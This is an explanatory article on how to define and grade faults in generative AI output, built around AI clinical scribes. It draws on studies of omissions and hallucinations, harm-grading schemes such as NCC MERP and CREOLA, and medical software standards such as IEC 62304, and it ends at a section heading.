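# Defining a fault for generative systems whose errors are not pass or fail

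## What is a fault, and why is it hard to define one for free text?

A reliability requirement is a written statement of how often a system may fail under given conditions of use. Engineers write such requirements for telephone exchanges, the protection systems of nuclear power plants and much ordinary software. To check whether a system meets its requirement, they have to decide, on each of many occasions, whether it failed. This is usually easy for a reactor's protection system, because the reactor either shut down on demand or kept running. It is much harder for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. If a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, writes a page with thirty correct sentences and two wrong ones, and leaves out something the reader needed to know, it is unclear whether the model has failed.

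Doctors who use AI scribes face this question daily. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. A small error in the note can injure a patient, and researchers have studied these errors closely.

### Fault, error, failure

The standard engineering definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service the user receives departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state of the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose a hospital program calculates doses from body weight, and a programmer typed the wrong factor for converting pounds to kilograms. The wrong factor is the fault, and it lies dormant as long as everyone enters kilograms. When a nurse enters pounds,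 the program stores a wrong weight, which is the error. The program fails when it displays the wrong dose. If the nurse re-enters the weight in kilograms before asking for a dose, the error disappears without causing a failure.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, not by its written specification. A program can therefore comply with its specification and still fail because the specification was wrong, and people may find this out only from the consequences. Failures, they conclude, "can be subjective and disputable". So even conventional software never had a perfectly crisp test for failure, but its failures did have a cause that someone could find and repair. According to *Software Reliability*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, a software failure reflects a fault that was in the code from the start. A language model has no comparable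 line of code, because its output depends on billions of numerical weights. When it leaves an allergy out of a patient's note, engineers can seldom identify the weights responsible.

From here on, "error" means a false or unsupported statement in a text, or the omission of something the text should contain. "Fault" means an error, or a set of errors, that counts against the system under the written requirement. Both are visible in the output, so they come later in the chain than what Avižienis and colleagues call faults and errors. A fault in this sense is close to what they call a failure.

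Even where engineers can find the causes, it is useful to count the failures users meet, because the number of causes is a poor guide to how often users meet them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recalls a study of nine large IBM software products from the 1980s. About a third of the observed faults (causes, in the older sense) each led to a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred of those lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

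Reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. In *Chapter 1* of his handbook of software reliability engineering, Lyu notes that the period can be measured in program runs or transactions instead of clock time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an LLM's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure. The tasks follow an operational profile, which lists the demands users make and how often they make them.

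Zhao gives the arithmetic for a simple case. Let P(x) be the share of uses in which the input is x, and let f(x) be the system's output. Let O be the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether the output was a failure, giving 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure on one use is then

p = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x)),

with the sum running over all inputs. If the uses are independent of one another, the probability that N of them all go well is (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a hundred, a run of a hundred uses passes without failure about 37% of the time. All of this rests on O, and O has only two values.

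### A sample note

Suppose that a doctor speaks to a patient by telephone and an AI scribe drafts the note. The note is invented, and it contains four errors:

- E1: the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy, and the note leaves it out.
- E2: the note records a physical examination that never took place.
- E3: the patient said "yesterday", and the note turns this into a calendar date, the wrong one.
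- E4: the note misspells the clinic's name.

E1 is an omission. E2 and E3 are hallucinations, here meaning content that the source material does not support, although E3 started from something the patient said.

Errors like these occur in practice. In a test reported in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known" and got nine dates of birth wrong. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, reports that such systems have documented examinations that never occurred. Clinicians do something similar without AI. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared 49 notes by US clinicians with transcripts of the visits. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the transcripts did not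 support. The researchers suspect that the cause is templates that fill notes with ready-made text.

Now apply the oracle. Is the sample note a 1 or a 0?

### Why free text resists a yes-or-no test

One obstacle is that there is no right answer to compare the note with. In *What Does It Mean When Machine Learning Makes a Mistake?*, Kirmer contrasts a model that predicts house prices with one that writes prose. The first has a goal everyone understands and a number that shows how close it came. Judging the second is more like grading papers. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such tasks as having a potentially infinite number of valid solutions.

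In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) had 12 models, mostly from 2024, write clinical notes from 112 transcripts of role-played consultations. Each model processed each transcript ten times, on settings meant to suppress randomness. For three models, including GPT-4o, no two of the ten notes from a typical transcript matched word for word. Yet every model's typical score on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning was above 96%. A checker that required one exact wording would have rejected notes that differed only in style. But the similarity measure may miss important errors, since it compares whole texts, and a note missing its only line about an allergy would still be very similar to one that included it. Consistency doesn't prove quality either, since the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, wrote identical notes on all ten runs, and they were the least similar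 to the experts' notes.

A second difficulty is that the sample note contains four errors that have little in common, and the oracle has to reduce them to a single 0 or 1. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that their mathematics also works with a score anywhere between 0 and 1, but somebody would then have to say what 0.4 of a failure means to a patient.

Omissions are even harder to define than false statements, because a reader can identify one only by comparing the note with a list of what it should have contained, and somebody has to draw up that list. In *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, researchers sorted the items that staff discussed into 1,230 major ones, 545 minor ones and 381 that were not significant. They then checked the handwritten or typed notes for the major and minor items and found that 28.3% of the major ones were missing. Sorting the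 items differently would have changed that percentage, even with the same notes. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, deciding what a record can safely leave out takes judgement. Weiner and colleagues found that most of the issues patients raised never reached the notes, and they suggest several explanations, including that the clinician may have forgotten the issue or may have preferred to give priority to another. A reader can't tell from the note whether the clinician forgot the issue, which is an error, or left it out deliberately, which may be good note-writing.

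How much an error matters also depends on how the reader uses the text. If "yesterday" was when a cold began, E3 hardly matters. If it was when the patient took too many paracetamol tablets, the same wrong date could be fatal, because the treatment depends on the hours since then. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that what counts as failure varies between applications and between the people concerned. Programmers can run code against test cases, while a legal analysis needs an expert's opinion and judging an email is partly a matter of taste. A list of bad sentences would therefore not be enough to define a fault, because the harm also depends on how a sentence is used.

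Finally, the same input can produce different outputs, even with newer models. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a set of models on the same questions three times under identical settings, and GPT-5.4's answers contained 549, 557 and 559 sentences. Zhao's formula treats f(x) as fixed, so one test of each input is enough. But a scribe that uses a language model may include the allergy on Monday and omit it on Tuesday when given the same recording.

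This last difficulty is the most tractable of the five. We can replace O(x, f(x)) with the proportion of outputs to x that fail and calculate the sum as before, though this takes more testing. More testing does not help with the other four, where testers have not agreed on what they are looking for. Zhao holds that LLMs call for more careful modelling, not a new meaning of reliability. That seems right about the probability, but the modelling has to start from a definition of failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, whose method accepts any well-defined definition of failure, say that a complete characterisation for LLMs "remains an open research challenge".

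### Two rules that are too simple

Counting every error as a fault is a clear rule that requires no judgement about severity, but almost nothing passes. In *Medical errors in primary care clinics*, a 2012 audit, 98% of 1,753 human-written records had at least one documentation error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that none of six AI scribes consistently produced error-free notes. The result also depends heavily on how closely the notes are checked. The auditing passes behind *One note in three* (2026) found 13,678 candidate errors in 565 AI-drafted notes, about 24 per note, but only about one note in three had an error that was confirmed on verification. The rule also hides differences between systems, since a scribe that misspells the clinic's name in every note has the same 100% failure rate as one that drops an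 allergy from every note.

The opposite rule counts an error only if it harms someone. This excludes the misspelling, but it counts E1 too late. A note without the allergy harms nobody until a clinician relies on it and prescribes penicillin, which might happen next week or in six years. It might never happen because the next doctor asks about allergies anyway, and then the scribe's error goes uncounted only because the doctor was careful. Nobody could apply the rule before putting a system into use, when a requirement is most useful. The rule also conflates two properties that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish, reliability, which concerns departures from what the system should do, and safety, which concerns unacceptable harm.

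A workable definition has to lie somewhere between the two, and one approach is to grade errors by the harm they could do. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by its potential to hurt the patient if nobody corrected it. They could do that on the day the scribe wrote the note, but their ratings were opinions about what might happen later.

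### What a definition has to settle

Counting faults requires choosing a unit. The sample note can be counted as one faulty note or as four errors. Suppose one scribe makes a single error in each of ten notes, and another writes nine clean notes and makes ten errors in the tenth. Both make ten errors, but all of the first scribe's notes are faulty and only one of the second's is. Zhao adds that for a chatbot the natural unit may be a whole conversation, since settling one billing dispute can take several exchanges.

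The definition also needs a reference standard, which is the material a reviewer checks the text against. A recording of the call is enough to establish E1 and E2. For E3, the reviewer also needs to know the date of the call. A recording doesn't help with E4, because a misspelling isn't audible. The choice of standard also matters if the patient is mistaken about the allergy, because a note that faithfully reports what the patient said agrees with the recording but is wrong about the patient.

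Severity is how bad the consequences could be if the error stays in. Rating it requires a set of levels and someone to assign them. Avižienis and colleagues leave the number of levels and their definitions to each application, but they fix the two ends of the scale. A failure is minor when the harm is about as large as the benefit that correct service would have brought, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger.

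Detectability is the likelihood that a given reader or checking program notices an error before it does harm. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that the system signals to its user from those it does not. A wrong sentence in a fluent note usually comes with no signal, so whoever reads the note has to catch the error. A definition must therefore specify whether it counts errors before or after the doctor corrects the note, and what kind of reader it assumes.

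The last choice is the permitted rate. Avižienis and colleagues describe the usual practice of setting a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity, and they call a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Zhao gives a made-up requirement for a customer-support chatbot that combines several of these choices. The operator accepts the system only if the evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations contain a failure of severity 3 or higher, such as materially incorrect advice or the disclosure of private account details. This specifies the unit, the severity threshold and the rate, and the reference standard would be in the accompanying rubric, the written criteria for graders. The requirement leaves out detectability, so it counts wrong advice the same whether the customer spots it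 at once or pays the wrong bill.

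## How do clinical researchers grade errors in notes?

Hospitals were grading errors long before anyone used a language model to write a note. Recent researchers have had to choose between two of the older schemes, one based on the harm an error did and the other on the harm it could do.

### Harm done and harm possible

In 1996 the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) saw the need for a standard way to sort medication errors. Its current index, NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that never reached the patient. C and D cover errors that reached the patient but did no harm, with D used when staff had to monitor the patient or intervene to make sure there was no harm. E to H cover harm, ranging from temporary harm that needed intervention to harm that required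 staff to keep the patient alive, for example by resuscitation. Category I covers errors that may have contributed to a patient's death.

E1, the missing penicillin allergy in the sample note, is in category A on the day of the call because it could cause a medication error. If a colleague later prescribes penicillin and the pharmacist stops the order, it becomes a B. If the patient takes the tablets and nothing happens, it is a C. A reaction that needs treatment makes it an E, a hospital stay an F, resuscitation an H and death an I. The grade depends on the pharmacist, the patient's immune system and chance, even though the note is the same in every case.

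Medical transcription auditors grade errors differently. Before AI scribes, doctors dictated notes, typists wrote them up, and auditors checked samples. Under AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025), a toolkit from the professional association for this work, auditors deduct three points for a critical error and one for a noncritical error. For a minor error, such as a simple misspelling, they deduct half a point, a quarter or nothing. Critical errors include those that affect a patient's safety or treatment, as well as billing, privacy or a court case. E2, the physical examination that never took place, would probably be critical because it could mislead the next doctor and the clinic might charge for it.

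AHDI's wording is inconsistent about whether an error must have caused harm or only have the potential to. The toolkit's formal definition covers an error that "adversely impacts patient safety", which suggests that the harm has already happened. A summary a page earlier, and the template policy that accompanies the toolkit, AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Specialist Quality Review* (2025), include errors that could affect patient safety. An auditor reviewing last week's notes can't wait to see whether anyone gets hurt, so in practice the auditor has to grade potential harm.

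Gates, Baysari and colleagues (2019), in *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors*, found almost fifty tools for grading the harm from medication errors, each designed for either actual or potential harm. To grade actual harm, assessors need a patient who experienced the error and a record of what happened next. To grade potential harm, they judge what such an error would normally be expected to do, whether or not it reached anyone. Researchers often use a tool designed for one kind of harm to grade the other, or report only "error severity" without saying which kind they mean. The NCC MERP index was designed for actual harm but has been used for both. In *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections*, researchers in Pakistan used its criteria to sort problems by the harm they might have caused.

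Grading errors by harm can change the conclusion drawn from an error rate. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* examined 217 dictated notes at three stages. The error rate was 7.4% in the raw output of the speech recognition software, 0.4% after a transcriptionist edited it and 0.3% after the doctor signed the note. But the share of errors that were clinically significant rose from 5.7% to 8.9% after the transcriptionist's edits. On these figures, transcriptionists cut the overall error rate about eighteenfold but the rate of clinically significant errors only about twelvefold. The ungraded rate therefore overstates what is still a large improvement.

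### Four kinds of error

Some researchers sort errors by what went wrong with the text and leave harm aside. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, took recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, turned them into scripts and had people read the scripts aloud while one of two commercial scribes listened. Medical residents, who had played the doctors, looked for errors in the 44 resulting draft notes. Two reviewers then put each error into one of four classes:

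- Omission: the scribe leaves out key information. One note on an ear examination failed to say which ear.
- Addition: the scribe inserts something inappropriate or irrelevant.
- Wrong output: the scribe gets something wrong that it was right to include, for example by linking a contrast agent to the wrong test.
- Irrelevant or misplaced text: the content is technically correct but doesn't suit the clinical context.

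The residents found 127 errors, about 2.9 per note, and 31 of the 44 notes had at least one. The two scribes made almost the same number, 66 and 61, but a buyer could not tell from those totals that they made different kinds of error. Omissions made up 83% of the first scribe's errors and 54% of the second's, while the second produced more irrelevant or misplaced text, with 15 instances against 4. A definition that counted only false, unsupported or missing content would exclude those 19 instances and make the second scribe look clearly better than the first.

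The four classes don't indicate how serious an error is. A missing allergy is an omission, but so is a missing trivial detail if someone judged it to be key information. Hose, Handley and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, added a grade of low, moderate or high clinical significance in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. They report 66 scribe errors from 11 visits, 83% of them omissions. These figures exactly match those for the first scribe, so the errors are probably the same ones. The researchers graded 55% of them low, 45% moderate and none high. They also graded 45 errors that chatbots made in answering patients' medical questions. Omissions were again the most common type, but a quarter of the chatbots' errors were of high significance, so the most common type of error does not show how dangerous a system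 is.

### Errors that could change what a doctor does

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor if it could not. Their reviewers used the CREOLA platform (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI).

The researchers ran 18 experiments, nearly all on GPT-4, changing the prompt or another part of the process each time. Each experiment produced 25 notes, 450 in all, from transcripts of consultations, mostly mock ones in primary care. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript and counted it as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also read every sentence of the transcript and marked it as omitted if it was clinically relevant and the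 note left it out. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%), 286 of them major. Plain fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, where the note denies something relevant that came up in the conversation, and the researchers considered these the most worrying. The rest mixed up separate topics or invented a cause for a symptom.

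Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. This is right for individual errors, but the notes had so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

### Per sentence or per note

A hallucination rate of 1.47% sounds low, partly because the unit is a sentence and nobody reads or signs a single sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences and the transcripts 110. Dividing the same counts by the number of notes gives a different impression:

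| How the errors are counted | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 450 notes | 84 | 286 |
| Per 100 sentences checked | 0.65 (sentences of the note) | 0.58 (sentences of the transcript) |
| Per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Major hallucinations look slightly more common than major omissions when counted per sentence, but they are less than a third as common when counted per note. The order reverses because the per-sentence rates divide hallucinations by the number of sentences in the note and omissions by the number in the transcript, which is almost four times as long. More irrelevant conversation would therefore lower a scribe's omission rate even if it made the same number of omissions.

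Together the two kinds come to an average of 0.82 major errors per note. The share of notes with a major error could be lower than 82%, because some notes may have had several. If the errors fell on notes at random, the share would be about 56%, and if they clustered in difficult consultations, it would be lower. A requirement that limits the proportion of faulty notes therefore needs a count of faulty notes, which can't be calculated from an average.

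Counting omissions in transcript sentences can also inflate the omission rate, because one missing fact may span several sentences. If the doctor in the sample consultation asked about allergies, the patient mentioned penicillin and the doctor asked what happened last time, E1 could count as three or more omitted sentences.

The result of a transcription audit also depends on the unit scored. AHDI recommends a pass mark of 98 out of 100. If an auditor scores each document separately, one critical error takes off three points and the document fails. If the auditor instead divides the points lost by the number of lines and subtracts that percentage from 100, a document of 150 lines or more with one critical error still passes. The toolkit lists this as a disadvantage of scoring by the line, but it also warns that scoring by the document can misjudge a typist who is assigned long documents.

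### What CREOLA's averages describe

The rate of 0.82 major errors per note is an average over all the experiments, including prompts that Asgari and colleagues tried and discarded and one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes, so it doesn't describe any product. In the worst experiment, GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. Its 25 notes had 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, or 2.9 major errors per note. The best prompt for structured notes led to 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions, or 0.08 major errors per note. The two rates differ 36-fold with the same underlying model, so an error rate reported for a model means little unless the prompt is specified too.

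The best result probably overstates how well the system performs, because the researchers refined their prompts by testing them on the same 25 consultations, and the prompts may do worse on new ones. They also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and two of them reviewed all the annotations and scored the clinical impact of the errors. The researchers declared no competing interests.

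The researchers report that their best prompts brought major errors below the rates published for human note-takers. But the human rates, one error and four omissions per note, came from an earlier study that counted errors of every severity. A fairer comparison would include the AI notes' minor errors too. With the best structured prompt, that gives 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, which is still below the human rates, though by a smaller margin for omissions. When the company's own clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

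### Physicians grading their own notes

CREOLA has only two grades, so a wrong antibiotic dose and a fatal one are both major errors, although Asgari and colleagues then graded the major errors on a five-level table of harm. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot at the University of California, Davis, uses a finer scale of 0 to 5, which runs from negligible risk to a potentially serious and imminent risk of harm. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes, and they rated 356 of their own.

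They reported omissions in 18% of those notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% had what the survey called accidental inclusions, meaning things said during the visit that the scribe recorded inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person. Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, had an error that the physician rated 4 or 5.

These are percentages of notes, and each note gets at most one rating per type of error. A note with three omissions counts once, so the figures can't be compared directly with Biro's 2.9 errors per note. The physicians worked without recordings, typically about four hours after the visit, and were to report an omission if the draft lacked something they would have written themselves. A doctor who was in the room has the advantage of knowing whether a wrong date matters for that patient. But the reference standard is the doctor's memory and taste, so two doctors could disagree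 about the same draft without either making a mistake.

The researchers' table of ratings merges errors graded 0 with notes that raised no concern, so the results don't show these errors separately. Yet some of them are hallucinations by any ordinary definition. In one example, the scribe inserted advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave. The figure of 11.5% therefore covers only the hallucinations that physicians thought could matter.

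Their other examples show similar mistakes at different grades. Errors in medication instructions appear at four levels:

- Grade 2: the note said to take a drug for a month, when the physician had made continuing it conditional.
- Grade 3: the note added an instruction to increase the dose if symptoms improved, contrary to the treatment plan.
- Grade 4: the plan contained an improper dose.
- Grade 5: the note wrongly said that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

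A false history of osteoporosis got a 3, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes got a 4. Omitting a spine clinic appointment got a 1, while omitting a CT scan the clinician had discussed got a 5.

Some of this variation is legitimate, because a wrong dose is far more dangerous with some drugs than with others, and the physicians knew their patients. But the researchers defined only the two ends of the scale and left the rest to each physician's judgement, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between a 3 and a 5 comes from the errors and how much from the raters. The researchers acknowledge that scores could vary between institutions and departments and would need local calibration.

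The variation matters most near a threshold. The pilot's conclusion that 94.7% of notes were free from significant errors holds if only grades 4 and 5 count as significant. One grade 3 error was a false statement that the patient was on methadone, an opioid. If a hospital also counted grade 3 as significant, the share of notes with a significant error could rise from 5.3% to as much as 15%.

### Frequent errors and a low average

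Researchers can also report severity as an average. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the original note. Only 33 summaries were free of errors, while 42 contained a hallucination and 47 left out something clinically relevant. One senior emergency physician then scored each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential death), on a scale the researchers had adapted from one for actual harm. The average score was 0.57.

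Both findings are correct, but they leave very different impressions. The researchers' breakdown lists 122 errors, most of which must have scored 0 or 1 for the average to be so low. Three scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. In one of these, which the physician scored 6, GPT-4 filled a gap in the note by stating that a patient's vertigo was likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two, each scored 4, were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response to a suspected stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The average does not show these three errors, but three in 100 summaries would be a lot for a busy department.

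An average per error is also a poor target because harmless errors lower it. If GPT-4 had made another 122 errors, all harmless, the average would have halved to about 0.29, even though the summaries would have been worse and patients no safer. Dividing the total score by the number of summaries avoids this, because harmless errors then leave the result unchanged.

In this study, hallucinations had the lowest average harm, 0.42, against 0.67 for omissions. This seems to conflict with the results of Asgari and colleagues, whose reviewers graded hallucinations as major far more often than omissions. Much of the difference is probably due to what counted as a hallucination. Fifteen of the 48 in the emergency summaries came from GPT-4 filling in words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' privacy, which could not happen with a complete note. Others were standard advice about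 follow-up or when to return to hospital, which was often appropriate but absent from the original note. When the researchers excluded these cases, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

Whether added standard advice should count as an error depends on the purpose of the text. It is false in a record of what the doctor said, but it might be useful in a leaflet for the patient. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* argues this for documents that explain cancer test results to patients. These documents need explanations that the source lacks, so a scheme that treats every addition as an error would penalise safe and helpful text. The paper instead uses its own scheme, with four types of error and three levels of severity.

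### Grading the sample note

The sample note has one error of each awkward kind. A careful reviewer might grade it like this:

| Error | Biro's four classes | CREOLA | 0 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, missing penicillin allergy | Omission | Major omission | 4 or 5 |
| E2, examination that never took place | Addition | Major hallucination if the findings could affect care | 2 to 4, depending on the findings |
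| E3, wrong date for "yesterday" | Wrong output | Minor for a cold, major for an overdose | 1 or 2 for a cold, 5 for an overdose |
| E4, misspelled clinic name | Wrong output | Probably not counted | 0, so not counted |

E1 is the easiest to grade. One of CREOLA's reviewers marked a note as having a major omission because it did not say that the patient had no allergies, and leaving out a real allergy is plainly worse. The Davis physicians published no example of a missing allergy, but they rated an improper dose 4, and a drug the patient should not have at all is at least as dangerous.

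The grade for E2 depends on what the invented examination found. If the note records that the lungs were clear, the next doctor may see no reason to listen to them, which could delay a diagnosis of pneumonia. If the note records only that the patient looked well, the error is less likely to change anyone's decision. The Davis examples range from 0 for invented advice to 4 for an invented diagnosis of diabetes, so a reviewer could justify a wide range of grades for E2.

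To grade E3, a reviewer has to know why the date is in the note. The nearest Davis example is a wrong timeline for exposure to COVID-19, which got a 2. A wrong timeline for a paracetamol overdose would deserve a 5. Both CREOLA and the Davis scale allow for this difference because the reviewer grades the error in its context. Biro's classes can't be used to record this difference. They also put E3 in the same class as E4, though hardly anyone would consider the two errors equally serious.

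Neither graded scheme would count E4, the misspelled clinic name, as an error. A CREOLA reviewer checks whether the transcript supports the sentence, and a transcript that names the clinic supports a sentence that gets one letter of the name wrong. A Davis physician could report the misspelling but would presumably give it a 0, and the results would then treat it as no error. Under the older AHDI scheme, an auditor could deduct a fraction of a point, though the toolkit advises against penalising occasional slips of this kind.

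### Is potential harm only a guess?

A critic could say that these grades are guesses about events that haven't happened. The reviewer who grades E1 can't know whether anyone will prescribe penicillin to this patient. The word "could" also sets no lower limit on likelihood, because almost any error could kill in some scenario. For example, a misspelled clinic name could send a critical test result to the wrong place.

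The objection is partly right. An earlier review that Gates and colleagues describe found that only two of 40 tools for grading the harm from prescribing errors had both acceptable agreement between raters and evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. The Davis researchers say that they did not try to build a rigorously validated instrument. But one of those two tools grades potential harm and the other, the NCC MERP index, grades actual harm, and clinicians have disagreed about grades of both kinds. Even after harm has happened, somebody has to judge whether the error caused it.

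Waiting for harm to occur also has problems. According to Gates and colleagues, only a small fraction of the errors that could cause harm do, since staff intercept many before they reach a patient. A hospital would therefore need a very large number of notes to compare two scribes by the injuries they caused. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of prescribing errors in children, needed 12 meetings of an expert panel to decide which errors had done harm, and it describes the process as laborious. The study checked for actual harm only among errors with a potential harm score of 3 or more, so the researchers had to grade potential harm first.

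Assessors of actual harm reconstruct events from the patient's records, and Gates and colleagues warn that poor records often make this hard. The problem is more basic when an AI scribe made the error, because the record itself is faulty. If a patient has a bad reaction to penicillin and the note never mentioned the allergy, a reviewer who reads the note a year later may conclude that nobody could have known, and miss the scribe's part in the harm. Incident reports are not yet a good substitute, since health systems are still setting up ways for staff to flag problems with AI, as Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes.

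So potential harm is the better basis for a requirement, but reviewers' guesses about it need limits. For medication errors, Gates and colleagues instruct assessors to assume that nobody noticed the error and that it reached the patient, and then to judge what harm it "would be expected" to cause. That wording excludes the far-fetched chains of events that "could" would allow. The reviewer also no longer has to predict whether a doctor will prescribe penicillin, only what would be likely to happen if a doctor relied on the note and did. The judgement therefore doesn't depend on what actually happened to the patient.

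More raters would also help. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* used Dean and Barber's method, in which four or five experts independently score each error from 0 to 10 and the average becomes the grade. An average below 3 means the error is minor, and one above 7 means it is severe. By comparison, a single physician assigned every harm score to the emergency summaries, and each Davis physician rated alone. Asgari and colleagues had two reviewers for every note, who could choose between only two grades.

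A hospital can't predict from even a careful grade of this kind how many patients its scribe will injure. It would also need to know how often an error survives the doctor's review and how often a later reader acts on it, and none of these studies of AI-drafted text followed errors that far.

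## How do medical software standards grade failure?

Clinical researchers grade errors they have already found in a text, but companies that make medical software have to think about severity earlier, when they decide how carefully to build the product. Two international standards guide them. IEC 62304 covers developing and maintaining medical device software, and ISO 14971 covers managing a device's risks. In England, companies that supply digital products to the National Health Service (NHS) must also follow a clinical safety standard called DCB0129. Each standard includes a way to grade harm, which a hospital might try to borrow to define a fault for its AI scribe.

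### Classes A, B and C

IEC 62304 first appeared in 2006, and an amendment in 2015 changed how manufacturers classify their software. The American edition, AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), combines the two texts. A manufacturer assigns software to class A, B or C in three steps:

1. Decide whether the software could contribute to a hazardous situation, which is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm. If it couldn't, the software is in class A.
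2. If it could, decide whether the risk is acceptable once controls outside the software are taken into account, such as a mechanical stop that limits how far a motor can move. If it is, the software is still in class A.
3. If the risk is unacceptable even with those controls, decide how bad the injury could be. The software is in class B if the worst possible injury is not serious, and in class C if someone could die or suffer a serious injury.

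An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The software can also cause the injury indirectly. AAMI's introduction gives the example of misleading information that could lead to the wrong treatment, and a faulty clinical note poses the same danger.

Suppose for now that the scribe behind the sample note counts as a medical device. E1, the missing penicillin allergy, could lead a colleague to prescribe penicillin and cause a fatal allergic reaction. The scribe therefore belongs in class C unless controls outside the software make the risk acceptable. The obvious control is the doctor's review before signing the note, but this didn't count under the 2006 text. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), written by experts from European device makers and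 certification bodies, explains that only hardware controls could lower the class, and only by one level. The amended definition of class A, quoted in Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)*, refers more broadly to controls "external to the SOFTWARE SYSTEM", so a manufacturer could now argue that the doctor's review counts.

If the argument succeeds, the scribe moves straight from class C to class A, skipping class B because the doctor's review makes a fatal reaction less likely but no less severe. The choice between the strictest class and the loosest can therefore depend on how well the manufacturer thinks doctors proofread. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*, a paper on equipment in operating rooms, applies a stricter rule, treating any risk of serious injury as unacceptable. Under that rule, the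 scribe stays in class C.

The class determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to work. According to LDRA (2023), a company that sells software testing tools, manufacturers test all medical software to some extent, but only class C requires a design detailed enough for programmers to build every unit correctly. Team-NB explains that in classes B and C, the manufacturer must also define a risk control for each way the software could contribute to a hazardous situation. Unclassified software defaults to class C, according to Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers.

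IEC 62304 classifies the software, so its classes don't grade the errors in the sample note. A scribe that omits one allergy in ten can be in the same class as a scribe that omits one in a million. E4, the misspelled clinic name, is not a class C error just because class C software made it. The standard also sets no permitted error rate, though IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, does. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes the four "safety integrity levels" in IEC 61508 as target probabilities of dangerous failure. The strictest works out at no more than one failure in 10,000 years for a safety function needed about once a year.

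IEC 62304 comes closest to grading different kinds of failure when it lets a manufacturer classify parts of a program separately. Each part takes the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents why that part can't contribute to equally severe harm. In a conventional records system, the module that prints the clinic's letterhead could be in class A while the one that stores allergies is in class C. Separating the classes is much harder with a scribe if the same language model writes both the clinic's name and the allergies.

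### Why software failure counts as certain

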